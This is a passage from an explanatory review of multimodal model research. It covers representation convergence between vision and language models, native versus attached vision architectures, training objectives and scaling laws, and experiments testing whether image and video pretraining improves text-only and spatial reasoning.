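Text-only models can be compared with networks that have only seen images, as well as with human measurements. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same representation of the world, whatever data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's cave, like the comparison in *Beyond Language Modeling*, but the conclusion is nearly the opposite. Images and text are both shadows of one reality, and Huh and colleagues think a good enough network can work back to that reality from either.

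A vision network's vectors and a language network's vectors have different lengths and unrelated coordinates, so one can't compare them directly. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network treats as similar. They take pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, give the pictures x to the vision network f<sub>img</sub> and the captions y to the language network f<sub>text</sub>, and calculate the similarity of every pair of items within each network:

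K<sub>img</sub>(i, j) = ⟨f<sub>img</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), f<sub>img</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>)⟩

K<sub>text</sub>(i, j) = ⟨f<sub>text</sub>(y<sub>i</sub>), f<sub>text</sub>(y<sub>j</sub>)⟩

The angle brackets stand for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. For each item, they then list its k nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists. The alignment score is the average share:

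alignment = average over i of (number of shared neighbours of item i) / k

Suppose k is 10. If three of a lighthouse picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision network are also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language network, that item scores 0.3. The original study used 1,024 pairs, so two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance with the same k.

Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicts text, the more closely the items it represents as similar match those that vision models represent as similar. Better vision models also match language models more closely. The researchers acknowledge that different sensors may capture different information, which would limit this agreement. For example, touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and no amount of training on touch alone can supply the colour.

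Several re-examinations published in 2026 make it hard to believe the strong form of the hypothesis, under which the choice between images and text would hardly matter. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 pairs are too few to test anything but coarse structure. In a small, varied collection, the nearest neighbours of a dog may be the other dogs, which any competent network will find, but in a much larger collection the network has to pick out the most similar dogs from thousands. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement collapses as the collection grows, unless k grows in proportion, which makes the test easier again. They also found that the gains in agreement from better language models level off for recent models.

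A larger network, or one with more layers to choose from, can get a higher similarity score by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues estimated this chance level by randomly breaking the pairing between items, and corrected the scores for it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend then largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items, but survived for measures that compare nearest neighbours. Networks are increasingly similar in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only "a very weak trend" with one of the overall measures.

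The evidence from recent models conflicts. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that agreement between vision and language models still rises with the language model's ability, provided the captions are clean and informative. If that is right, poor captions may explain some of the levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues saw. But even with good captions, a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same kind do.

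Language and vision networks therefore seem to sort the world into broadly similar groups, even though they learn from very different data. This similarity is far from enough to show that a text-only network has learned what images would have taught it.

### Visual abilities that come from text

A more practical test is to attach vision to a language model and see what it can already do. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a single linear projection from a vision network into a language model was enough to describe pictures and answer questions about them well. A single projection can translate vectors but can't do much reasoning, so most of the ability to use what the pictures show must already have been in the two networks. They also cite work in which language models wrote code that draws pictures, and the pictures were good enough to train a decent vision system.

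In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of text produce such abilities. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments, using 500,000 hours of processor time, in which they varied the text a language model learned from and then added vision. They conclude that a text-only model acquires two separate abilities that later help it with images, one for perceiving and one for reasoning. The reasoning ability comes mostly from code, mathematics and academic writing, keeps growing with more of that text, and carries over to reasoning about images.

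Many questions about images may be hard because of the reasoning rather than the seeing, which would help explain a result that is surprising if one expects visual ability to come from descriptions of how things look. To say which of two bars in a chart grew faster, a model has to read both bars and then compare two changes, and only the reading requires vision. A high score on a visual benchmark is therefore not necessarily evidence that a model learned much from images, since part of the score may come from what it learned from text.

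### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

All of this evidence shows what information a network holds, but it shows less about whether that information fits together. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that a network can predict very well even when its information doesn't fit together. They studied networks trained on sequences from systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as taxi rides through city streets, games and logic puzzles.

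Their two tests examine which continuations the network accepts, rather than its activations. The first, sequence compression, considers two taxis that take different streets to the same junction. The same onward routes are open to both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either ride. The second, sequence distinction, considers taxis that end up at different junctions. Some onward routes will be open to one taxi and not the other, and the network should accept those routes only for the taxi that can take them.

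Checking only the next turn would miss both kinds of error. Two junctions may allow the same turns and differ only three streets later. A network that confuses them makes no mistake at the next turn, so its accuracy looks perfect even though its map is wrong.

Vafa and colleagues found that neural networks could give good taxi directions even when the map they had learned was incoherent, and that detours exposed the incoherence. A driver who knows the streets can find another way round a closed road, but a network may fail to if it has mostly learned which turns follow others. The study's tests work only for systems that researchers can describe completely as a set of states and rules, so nobody can yet apply them to something like a large language model's representation of a kitchen.

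In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts the orbits of planets had learned Newton's laws or only patterns that happen to fit orbits. They repeatedly trained the network a little further on small artificial datasets that fit the laws, and looked at how it generalized to new cases. If it had learned the laws, it should have generalized in line with them, but it did not, even though it predicted orbits well.

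This is direct evidence against the "must" in Sutskever's detective example. It doesn't depend on the kind of data, so a network that predicts video accurately could have the same defect.

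## How is one model trained on text, images and video together?

What a network can learn from images depends on which of its parameters are trained on images and what it is trained to predict. The earliest design still in use does not connect images to a language model. Later designs either attach a vision component to an already trained language model or train a single network on all the types of data from the start.

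### Matching images to captions

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced early in 2021, has two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that each turn their input into a single vector. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim, Sutskever and colleagues, 2021) describes how they trained it on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them.

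At each step, the training program takes N images and their N captions and computes a similarity score s<sub>ij</sub> for every image i and caption j. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the N real pairs and lower those of the N² − N false ones. For image i, the loss is

loss<sub>i</sub> = −ln( exp(s<sub>ii</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>ij</sub>) )

and there is a matching term for each caption. Suppose a photograph scores 5 with its own caption and 3 and 2 with two others. The formula then gives the right caption a probability of 0.84, for a loss of 0.17. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time, so each step involved more than a billion false pairings.

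The researchers first trained the model to predict each caption word for word. It learned to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard image collection, a third as fast as a model that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Training a model to match whole captions to images was another four times faster. People write such different things next to a photograph that predicting the exact words is mostly wasted effort. LeCun makes a similar complaint about predicting carpet texture.

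CLIP compares its two vectors only after both encoders have finished, so the words of a question can't affect how it processes the image. It can pick the best of several captions but can't write one. Its text encoder was small, with 63 million parameters in the basic version, and GPT-3 didn't use anything CLIP learned from images. However, CLIP's image encoder proved very useful to engineers adding vision to language models.

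### Attaching vision to a finished language model

The dominant approach, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is to connect a trained image encoder to a trained language model through a projection layer. This layer converts the encoder's vectors to the length the language model uses. The converted vectors then enter the language model alongside the text tokens, and training continues on images with text.

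The engineers decide which parts this training may change. If they train only the projection, as in the 2022 experiment that Huh and colleagues cite, images can't alter anything the language model has learned. Usually they train the language model too, but by then it has already been trained on trillions of words. To add vision to its text-only comparison model, *Beyond Language Modeling* first trains only the projection, then trains both the projection and the language model on a set of questions about images. It leaves the image encoder fixed throughout.

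This approach saves compute by reusing two networks that took a lot of compute to train. But Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* that biases from text-only training could keep the model from fully using the connections between words and images.

### Training one network from the start

In native multimodal pretraining, engineers start with random parameters and train on text and images together. Shukor and colleagues tested how much the architecture matters when they do this. In an early-fusion model, image patches go through a single simple layer and straight into the main network. In a late-fusion model, a vision encoder processes them first. (Writers often use "late fusion" for attaching vision to a finished language model, but engineers can also train a late-fusion model from scratch.)

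In a comparison of 457 models with up to 4 billion parameters, early fusion and late fusion improved at almost the same rate as each other when compute increased. Early fusion did slightly better among small models, trained faster and used less memory. After some further training on questions about images, it averaged 47.6 percent on a set of tests, against 46.8 percent for late fusion. So the separate vision encoder used in late fusion offered no inherent advantage, at least at these sizes.

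Developers usually choose between training a model from scratch and starting from an existing language model. Shukor and colleagues compared these options too, using a language model with 1 billion parameters that had already learned from more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but needed up to 1 trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with images. They conclude that native training could be more efficient, which could be true if one counts the 2 trillion tokens as part of the other model's training. A company that has already paid for a language model has little reason to count them, which probably helps explain why attaching vision to one remains the usual approach.

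The model in *Beyond Language Modeling* is only partly native. Its main network starts from random parameters, but its default vision encoder, SigLIP 2, was already trained on captioned images and stays frozen, so some of the model's ability with images comes from that earlier training. The paper also tests a version that takes in raw pixels instead. This version generated worse images, but it was not far behind at answering questions about images, and it predicted text slightly better than any version with an encoder. Wu and colleagues use no pretrained encoder, so their results are a cleaner test of native training.

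Companies make similar claims. Shukor and colleagues cite Google's Gemini (2023) when they define native models. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) announced a 19-billion-parameter model that the company says it trained from scratch to understand and generate text, images and video, and to control robots. The model has one stream of layers for understanding and another for generation. The two streams share attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw information from one another. In a recorded session, the model draws a lighthouse, puts a box around it, turns the picture into a video and adds a snowstorm.

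The session shows how much one model can do, but not whether training on all the data together improved any of those abilities. To find out, researchers have to train otherwise similar models without some of the data. Papers on these experiments describe the architectures and data mixtures, but outsiders can't fully repeat the work because some of the data is private. Shukor and colleagues used 400 million private image-caption pairs, and *Beyond Language Modeling* used an in-house collection of Shutterstock images.

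### How an image becomes tokens

*Beyond Language Modeling* prepares an image in these steps:

1. The program resizes the image to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. It cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. There are 16 rows of 16 patches, so 256 in all.
3. Each patch consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the rest of the image. In the raw-pixel version, the program skips this step.
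4. A linear layer converts each vector to the length that the main network uses.
5. The 256 vectors go into the sequence in order, between a marker for the start of an image and a marker for its end.

Some earlier models instead replaced each image patch with a code from a fixed list. The network could then predict images the way it predicts text, one code at a time, but a fixed list can't preserve every detail of a patch.

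*Beyond Language Modeling* treats a video as a series of images, one for each second. At 256 tokens per image, a minute of video becomes 60 × 256 = 15,360 tokens. A minute of speech at 150 words a minute is only about 200 tokens of text, so the video is about 77 times as long. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so training on the video also takes about 77 times as much compute. The paper's training sequences hold 4,096 tokens, which fits only 15 frames, so the network cannot connect two events a minute apart during training.

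Much of this computation is repetitive, because when the camera is still, most patches are nearly the same from one second to the next. Yet one frame a second is too few to show many events. A cup that falls from a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, so the video may show it on the table in one frame and in pieces in the next.

Larger patches reduce the number of tokens. Wu and colleagues use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which would divide the same image into 49 tokens, but each token would represent five times as many pixels. Smaller patches quickly increase the computation needed. Larger images do too, because doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches. Shukor and colleagues list high-resolution images as an unsolved difficulty for early fusion.

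### What the network has to predict

For text, *Beyond Language Modeling* uses the ordinary next-token loss. For images it uses flow matching, in which the network learns to turn noise into a picture. The training program takes the clean vectors z<sub>0</sub> of an image, draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

z<sub>t</sub> = (1 − t)ε + t z<sub>0</sub>

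The network receives the mixture and has to predict z<sub>0</sub> − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the clean image. Its prediction is v, and the loss is the squared error:

L<sub>flow</sub> = average of ‖v(z<sub>t</sub>, t, context) − (z<sub>0</sub> − ε)‖²

For example, if one number in a vector has a clean value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25, then the mixture is −0.1 and the correct prediction is 1.2. Moving the remaining three quarters of the way gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the clean value.

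To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network 25 times, moving the vectors slightly in the predicted direction each time. A separate decoder then turns the vectors into pixels. This method largely avoids the blur LeCun described, because different starting noise leads to different sharp images instead of an average of them.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

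L = 1.0 × L<sub>text</sub> + 3.0 × L<sub>flow</sub>

The text and image losses are on different scales, so multiplying the image loss by 3 doesn't make images three times as important. One of the paper's models had a text loss of about 2.7 and an image loss of about 0.48, so images contributed only about 1.4 to the sum even after weighting.

The choice of weights is a compromise. In one experiment, the researchers let the weights adjust themselves to the size of each loss. On a benchmark called DPG, which scores how well generated images match their descriptions, the model rose from 0.570 to 0.612. Its text perplexity got worse, from 15.06 to 15.36. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.)

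### Models that only predict the text

Shukor and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, compute the loss on text tokens alone. Images still affect the network, because the training program traces each error in predicting a caption back through the image tokens that contributed to it and adjusts the parameters that processed them. But the network learns only visual details that help it predict text, and it learns nothing from video without words. In the earlier example of rough and smooth objects, the captions contain no clues about texture, so nothing in training pushes the network to represent it, even though every image shows it.

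In *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same group measured how much images contribute under this objective. At each of six sizes, they trained two models on the same text in the same order, one with real image patches and the other with the same blank token in place of every patch. The blanks always made the text in image documents harder to predict. At the model sizes that gave the lowest loss, the gap grew from 3.35 percent to 8.09 percent as compute rose about 24-fold, so images became more useful as training scaled up. On documents without images, the difference was never more than about 0.13 percent. The researchers warn that the growth curve may not repeat exactly, because all their measurements come from one set of training runs.

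### Predicting features instead of pixels

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learns from video without text and without generating any images. It follows LeCun's proposal to predict an abstract representation of what is missing. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut each video into blocks that are 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames long, which halves the number of tokens compared with cutting up every frame. The program hides some of the blocks, and an encoder E turns the visible ones, x, into vectors. A predictor P then has to work out the vectors of the hidden blocks from these and from the hidden blocks' positions, Δ. The correct answers come from a second encoder, Ē, which receives the whole video y:

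loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖<sub>1</sub>

The double bars with the small 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences, which the program computes only for the hidden blocks.

If the encoders gave every block the same vector, the predictor would always be right even though the encoders had learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues set Ē's parameters to a slowly moving average of E's past parameters, rather than adjusting them to reduce the loss. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, says that models of this type are less prone to collapse than earlier ones but can still collapse.

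The same pressure helps in moderation, because it lets the encoder leave out unpredictable details, as LeCun wants. But some of these details matter. Nobody can predict how a coin will land, yet an encoder that drops the result loses what a viewer wanted to know.

The first V-JEPA learned only by predicting features, and *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) reports that it did well on tasks that depend on fine details of motion, where large image models fell short. A later version, V-JEPA 2.1, also computes a loss on the visible blocks. According to *Human-JEPA* (2026), this loss gives it detailed features for each part of the picture.

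V-JEPA 2 can't answer questions by itself, so Assran and colleagues attached it to a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The combined model scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, which was the best result for a model of that size at the time. A network can therefore learn useful visual features without captions, but the language model gets these features only after its own pretraining.

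### Competition for parameters

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. If text and images share all these layers, an adjustment that helps with one may hurt the other. *Beyond Language Modeling* reduces this conflict by giving text and images separate feed-forward layers but shared attention layers. In one comparison, this lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and raised the DPG score from 0.45 to 0.47.

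A mixture-of-experts model learns during training how to divide its parameters. It replaces each feed-forward layer with many small ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In the version that *Beyond Language Modeling* examines most closely, the router picks 16 of 256 experts. That model has 13.5 billion parameters but uses 1.5 billion per token, so it takes about as much compute to run as a much smaller model.

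The experts specialised without anyone assigning them to text or images. Far more came to handle mainly text, even though training included a term that encourages even use of all experts. Generating an image and describing one mostly used the same experts. Shukor and colleagues also found specialisation in a simpler model with eight experts, strongest in the first and last layers. They got better results from a learned router than from a fixed rule that sends text to one expert and images to another.

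Replacing separate text and image layers with a mixture of experts lowered perplexity from 15.06 to 12.49 and raised DPG from 0.57 to 0.63. The paper presents this as a remedy for competition, but its comparisons with single-purpose models suggest that most of the gain comes from something else. The table shows results at the largest training budget. FID measures how much generated images, as a group, differ from real ones. Lower is better for both perplexity and FID.

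| Model | Ordinary (dense) | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, perplexity | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Text and images, perplexity | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Image generation only, FID | 41.5 | 39.8 |
| Text and images, FID | 39.3 | 39.2 |

Using a mixture of experts helped the single-purpose models more than the combined model, even though each single-purpose model trains on only one kind of data and so has no competition between kinds of data. The simplest explanation is that a mixture of experts has many more parameters, which help any model. There was also little sign of such competition in the dense models, since the combined model was slightly better than the single-purpose ones on both measures.

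However, a model trained on both text and images needs more compute to predict text as well as a text-only model does. Wu and colleagues estimated the increase at about 4.7 percent with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, and about 16.9 percent with three for every ten. Adding those tokens to the text would raise training compute by 10 and 30 percent, which is more than enough to cover these increases. A developer who keeps all the text and adds images should therefore lose nothing on text, provided that the model size is well chosen.

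### More data or more parameters

Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between a larger model and more training data. Scaling laws, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs, guide that choice. Shukor and colleagues use the standard form

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that no amount of either can remove. Compute C is about 6ND, so a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. The lowest loss for a given C comes from

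N ∝ C<sup>a</sup> and D ∝ C<sup>b</sup>, with a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β)

On average, Shukor and colleagues found α = 0.301 and β = 0.335, which gives a = 0.53 and b = 0.47. Parameters and data should then grow at nearly the same rate. *Beyond Language Modeling* instead fitted a and b directly, and separately for text and images:

| Study | What the model predicts | a (parameters) | b (tokens) |
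|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | Plain text | 0.525 | 0.477 |
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | Image captions | 0.520 | 0.479 |
| *Beyond Language Modeling*, dense | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| *Beyond Language Modeling*, dense | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| *Beyond Language Modeling*, experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| *Beyond Language Modeling*, experts | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues, experts | Plain text | 0.65 | 0.35 |
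| Wu and colleagues, experts | Text in image documents | 0.62 | 0.38 |

In the dense-model figures from *Beyond Language Modeling*, 100 times the compute calls for 11 times as much text and a model 9 times as large for language, but 18 times as much visual data and a model 5.5 times as large for vision. The paper bases its claim that vision needs more data and language needs more parameters on this difference. The claim is about how fast these needs grow with compute, not how much data a model of a given size needs.

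Text and visual data share one network of a single size, and as that network grows, the visual data it needs increases faster than the text. The paper calculates that, relative to a model with 1 billion parameters, the ideal ratio of visual data to text is 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters and 51 times higher at 1 trillion. With a mixture of experts, the ratio is only about 5 and 10 times higher at those sizes, counting only the parameters in use. This smaller increase is a better argument for using experts than the perplexity scores are.

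Shukor and colleagues found hardly any difference between plain text and captions. Their finding is compatible with the result because their models don't produce images. Predicting a caption from a picture is still a language task, and the imbalance may appear only when a model has to predict the picture itself.

The exact figures are less reliable. For text alone, a ranges from 0.41 to 0.65 across the three studies, and the two that use experts to predict text differ the most. In *More Than Seeing*, two ways of analysing the same training runs gave 0.649 and 0.578. When Shukor and colleagues repeatedly resampled their own runs, the standard deviation of a was 0.09, almost as large as the 0.10 gap between text and images in *Beyond Language Modeling*. That gap comes from a single study with a consistent method, so its direction is more credible than its size, but forecasting for a trillion-parameter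 model magnifies any error.

The choice of video matters as well as the amount of visual data. When Assran and colleagues increased V-JEPA 2's training set from 2 million to 22 million videos and images, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by 1.0 point. Filtering a large YouTube collection to resemble smaller, carefully chosen datasets raised it by 1.4 points compared with using the same collection unfiltered.

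## Does visual training improve a model's answers when the question is only text?

In controlled experiments from 2026, adding images or video to pretraining made little difference to how well models handled text in general. Spatial questions were a partial exception, as models trained on images often did a few percentage points better on text-only tasks such as finding a way through a maze. This modestly supports the hope in Sutskever's 2020 essay that models would understand text better because of the images they had seen.

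### Taking the picture away

Most tests of multimodal models include a picture. A model trained on many photographs of kitchens may do well on a question about a new photograph because it can recognise a kettle. This is useful but doesn't show that the model has a fuller world representation. If visual training also improves the model's answers when the kitchen is described only in words, it must have changed the model's parameters in a way that helps without a picture. Researchers call this cross-modal transfer, here from vision to language.

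Text-only questions are the clearest test of whether images broaden a model's world representation, but scores may not improve even when images have broadened it. Training on images can raise a score only if the questions require knowledge the model didn't get from text. If models trained with and without images score equally on a law or chemistry exam, that is weak evidence about what a model learned from pictures.

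Researchers had looked for this kind of transfer before native multimodal models were common. Wu and colleagues cite vokenization, a 2020 method by Hao Tan and Mohit Bansal that adds visually grounded supervision to language model training. They also cite a 2024 paper titled "Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes". Sutskever's exchange rate also predicts that visual grounding helps when a model has little text, which is a reason to doubt that gains will be large in models trained on hundreds of billions of words.

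### What can pass for transfer

If a model trained on text and captioned images answers text questions better than a model trained on the same text alone, the improvement may not come from the images at all. The first model also trained for longer, and it trained on the captions, which are text and often describe where things are.

Giving both models the same compute creates a different problem, because the multimodal model then trains on less text. A simple comparison can hold either text or compute constant, but not both.

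*Beyond Language Modeling* argues that when multimodal training starts from a finished language model, it is hard to separate what that training taught from what the model had already learned. The paper's own models could still pick up a little language from their pretrained vision encoder, but this probably doesn't explain the text results, since the version without an encoder predicted text best.

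### Video, captions and text prediction

*Beyond Language Modeling* compares four models while holding the text constant at 520 billion tokens. The baseline trained only on text, and the other three also trained on 520 billion multimodal tokens. One of the three received raw video without any words, another received web images with captions, and the third received video, captioned images and video paired with actions. The researchers measured perplexity on held-out pages from the same web collection as the training text, and on a private collection called Notes, which resembles the training text less.

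On the web pages, the model with video did slightly better than the text-only model, the full mixture did slightly worse than text alone, and the model with captioned images did worst. On Notes, all three multimodal models did slightly worse than the text-only model, and they ranked in the same order among themselves.

The video model used about twice as much training compute, so its small gain is weak evidence that learning from video improves answers to text questions. The result is better evidence that video does no harm. That may depend on these models having separate feed-forward layers for text and images, which give video fewer ways to interfere with text processing.

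Since wordless video did no damage on ordinary web text, the researchers suspected the captions rather than the images. A caption is an odd kind of text, and a model that reads billions of them spends part of its training on a style that it will rarely meet elsewhere. To measure how odd, they took 100,000 samples from each collection, had a separate model turn each sample into a vector, and averaged the vectors. They then computed the cosine distance between each caption collection's average and that of the web text, where 0 would mean that the two averages point in the same direction:

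| Captions | Distance from web text |
|---|---|
| Original web captions | 0.196 |
| Shutterstock captions | 0.215 |
| Web images with captions rewritten by an AI model | 0.286 |

The two more distant collections harmed text prediction more, especially on Notes. The rewritten captions are extreme partly because the instructions asked for one or two dense sentences that did not begin with "A", "An" or "The". The explanation is plausible, but three collections are too few to establish it, and the Shutterstock collection also contains different images.

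In further experiments, the researchers combined 0 to 100 billion text tokens with 0 to 100 billion image tokens. Adding images to a fixed amount of text slightly improved perplexity on the web pages and slightly worsened it on Notes. Adding text to a fixed number of images consistently improved the generated images. Nearly all the benefit in these experiments went from language to vision, although the paper calls the two complementary.

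Its best-known result on mixing data also concerns vision. The researchers trained models on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned images or plain text. Each model answered questions about images better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions alone. This is a good argument for varied training data, though repetition may explain some of the improvement. If the questions came from a collection the size of Cambrian-7M, the set of about seven million examples that the paper uses to prepare models for its visual tests, the model trained only on questions would have seen the same examples many times. Every test question came with a picture, so the result can't show that images help with text.

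At equal compute, the multimodal models were not consistently better or worse than the text-only models on the web pages. On Notes, the dense multimodal model had nearly the same perplexity as its text-only counterpart (23.7 and 23.8, respectively).

### More images, the same text

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, published in July 2026, compares models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each token). Every model was trained on 250 billion tokens of text, plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens. The models had no pretrained parts, so they inherited no knowledge from earlier training.

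The models did about equally well on 16 text benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday reasoning, among other things. One of the 16, SpatialEval, asks about mazes and maps described entirely in text, and here the models with the most images did better. The researchers report that the advantage was marginal in the two smallest models and much wider in the larger ones. These are the final scores at 3 billion active parameters:

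| Multimodal tokens added | Average of 16 text benchmarks | SpatialEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| 25 billion | 45.5 | 39.3 |
| 50 billion | 45.2 | 38.0 |
| 75 billion | 46.0 | 41.4 |

The gap of 5.5 points on SpatialEval partly reflects when training stopped. The text-only model had scored 40.3 at the previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) and then dropped by more than four points. Averaged over the last four checkpoints, the model trained with the most images scores 42.1 and the text-only model scores 38.1, a gap of about 4 points.

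Wu and colleagues suggest that spatial structure learned from images carries over to text. That may be true, but the model trained on the most images also had 30 percent more training data, including all the text that accompanied the images in web documents. That text may describe layouts and directions unusually often, which could also explain the result.

The same study has some evidence that this extra material helps with text in general. According to its fitted curves, a model trained on three multimodal tokens for every ten text tokens needed about 10 percent less compute on text to reach a given text loss, although its total compute was higher. Taken alone, this result looks like transfer from images.

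### Replacing the images with blanks

*More Than Seeing*, the October 2026 follow-up, keeps the extra text and removes only the image content. In each pair of models, one is trained with real image patches and the other with blanks, but both have the same text, sequence length and number of training steps. The comparison therefore controls for compute, captions and inherited knowledge.

They express the value of images as the relative increase in loss when the pictures are blank:

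gap = (loss with blanks − loss with images) / loss with images

If the loss is 2.00 with images and 2.16 with blanks, the gap is 8 percent. On text that accompanies images, the gap reached about 8 percent and grew roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.256. At that rate, ten times the compute multiplies the gap by about 1.8.

This growing gap does not show transfer. If a caption reads "a red bus outside the station", a model that sees the bus can predict "red" and "bus" more easily than a model that sees a blank image. The gap would exist even if nothing the first model had learned from pictures helped it with text alone. It could grow simply because bigger models with more training get better at reading pictures.

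On text without images, the gap averaged −0.006 percent, and the curves that Wu and colleagues fitted to the text loss of the two sets of models almost coincide. The 10 percent saving in the July study must therefore have come from something both sets of models share, either the text around the images or the additional training, and not from the images themselves.

This also fits the suspicion in *Beyond Language Modeling* that images themselves don't harm text prediction. The text accompanying the images seems to have helped in Wu and colleagues' study but hurt in *Beyond Language Modeling*. This may be because Wu and colleagues used both captioned images and whole web documents with images in them, whereas *Beyond Language Modeling* left out the web documents.

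A text loss is an average over a great many tokens, though, and most of them have nothing to do with how things look. A real improvement on sentences about left and right could disappear in it, so the researchers also compared benchmark scores. The image-trained model with 3 billion active parameters has the same scores in both papers, apart from rounding, on every text benchmark they share. It is apparently the same model, so its results count only once, but this makes it possible to line up three models:

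| Benchmark | Text only | Extra text with blanks | Extra text with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 text benchmarks | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard academic questions) | 24.9 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.8 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| BBH (logical reasoning) | 45.0 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 60.2 | 58.7 | 63.0 |

The average, which excludes SpatialEval, rises slightly at each step, but individual benchmarks move by several points in both directions, so a difference of half a point means little. The models with images had the higher average at four of the six sizes, by at most 0.8 points. Wu and colleagues point to their higher scores in coding, general understanding and common sense at the largest size. On HumanEval+, one of the two coding benchmarks, the model with images scored 21.3 percent against 18.3 percent, a difference of five problems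 out of 164.

### Spatial questions asked in words

For spatial reasoning, Wu and colleagues used 15 benchmarks in six groups, all with text as the only input. Each model first received five worked examples with their reasoning, then answered every question four times. The groups are:

- spatial relations, such as working out where one object lies relative to another from a chain of statements;
- localisation, which means identifying or counting objects in a described scene;
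- navigation, including mazes and lists of moves;
- geometry, such as naming a shape from the coordinates of its outline;
- physical common sense, a choice between two ways of achieving an everyday goal;
- symbolic planning, in which the model writes out the moves that build a tower of blocks.

Model size raised the average score far more than images did. Without any visual content, the average rose about 25 points, from 15.1 percent at the smallest size to 39.9 percent at the largest. With images, the largest model reached 44.3 percent, which is 4.4 points higher. That gap overstates the benefit of images, because the lead averaged only 1.9 points over the 13 checkpoints of the largest models.

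The table breaks this down using the study's full results. The two middle columns show final scores at the largest model size. The next column shows the image model's average lead across its 13 checkpoints, and the last shows the number of model sizes at which the image model had a higher final score.

| Task group | With images | With blanks | Average lead during training | Sizes where images led |
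|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 44.0 | 41.2 | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Localisation | 40.0 | 33.5 | 2.9 | 5 of 6 |
| Navigation | 44.6 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 5 of 6 |
| Geometry | 48.1 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 5 of 6 |
| Physical common sense | 61.2 | 57.5 | −0.3 | 5 of 6 |
| Symbolic planning | 27.6 | 21.0 | 5.2 | 2 of 6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the average lead during training that images help most steadily with localisation, navigation and symbolic planning, which require a model to keep track of an arrangement or update it move by move. They suggest that tasks in the other groups can more often be solved through language, rules or general knowledge.

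A lead that lasts throughout training is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model's 13 checkpoints come from a single training run and a chance difference early on can persist. On SIQA, which asks about social situations, the image model beat the blank model at all 13 checkpoints. The blank model may have scored low by chance, rather than because photographs of people teach something about social life. At the next size down, the blank model beat the image model 54.8 to 52.1, and at the largest size the text-only model also beat the blank model.

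Comparing models of different sizes is a better check because they come from separate training runs, although the study has only one run for each size and condition. Localisation and navigation also pass this check. The most consistent single result is on the mazes, where training with images raised the score by 2.9 to 8.3 points at every size except the smallest.

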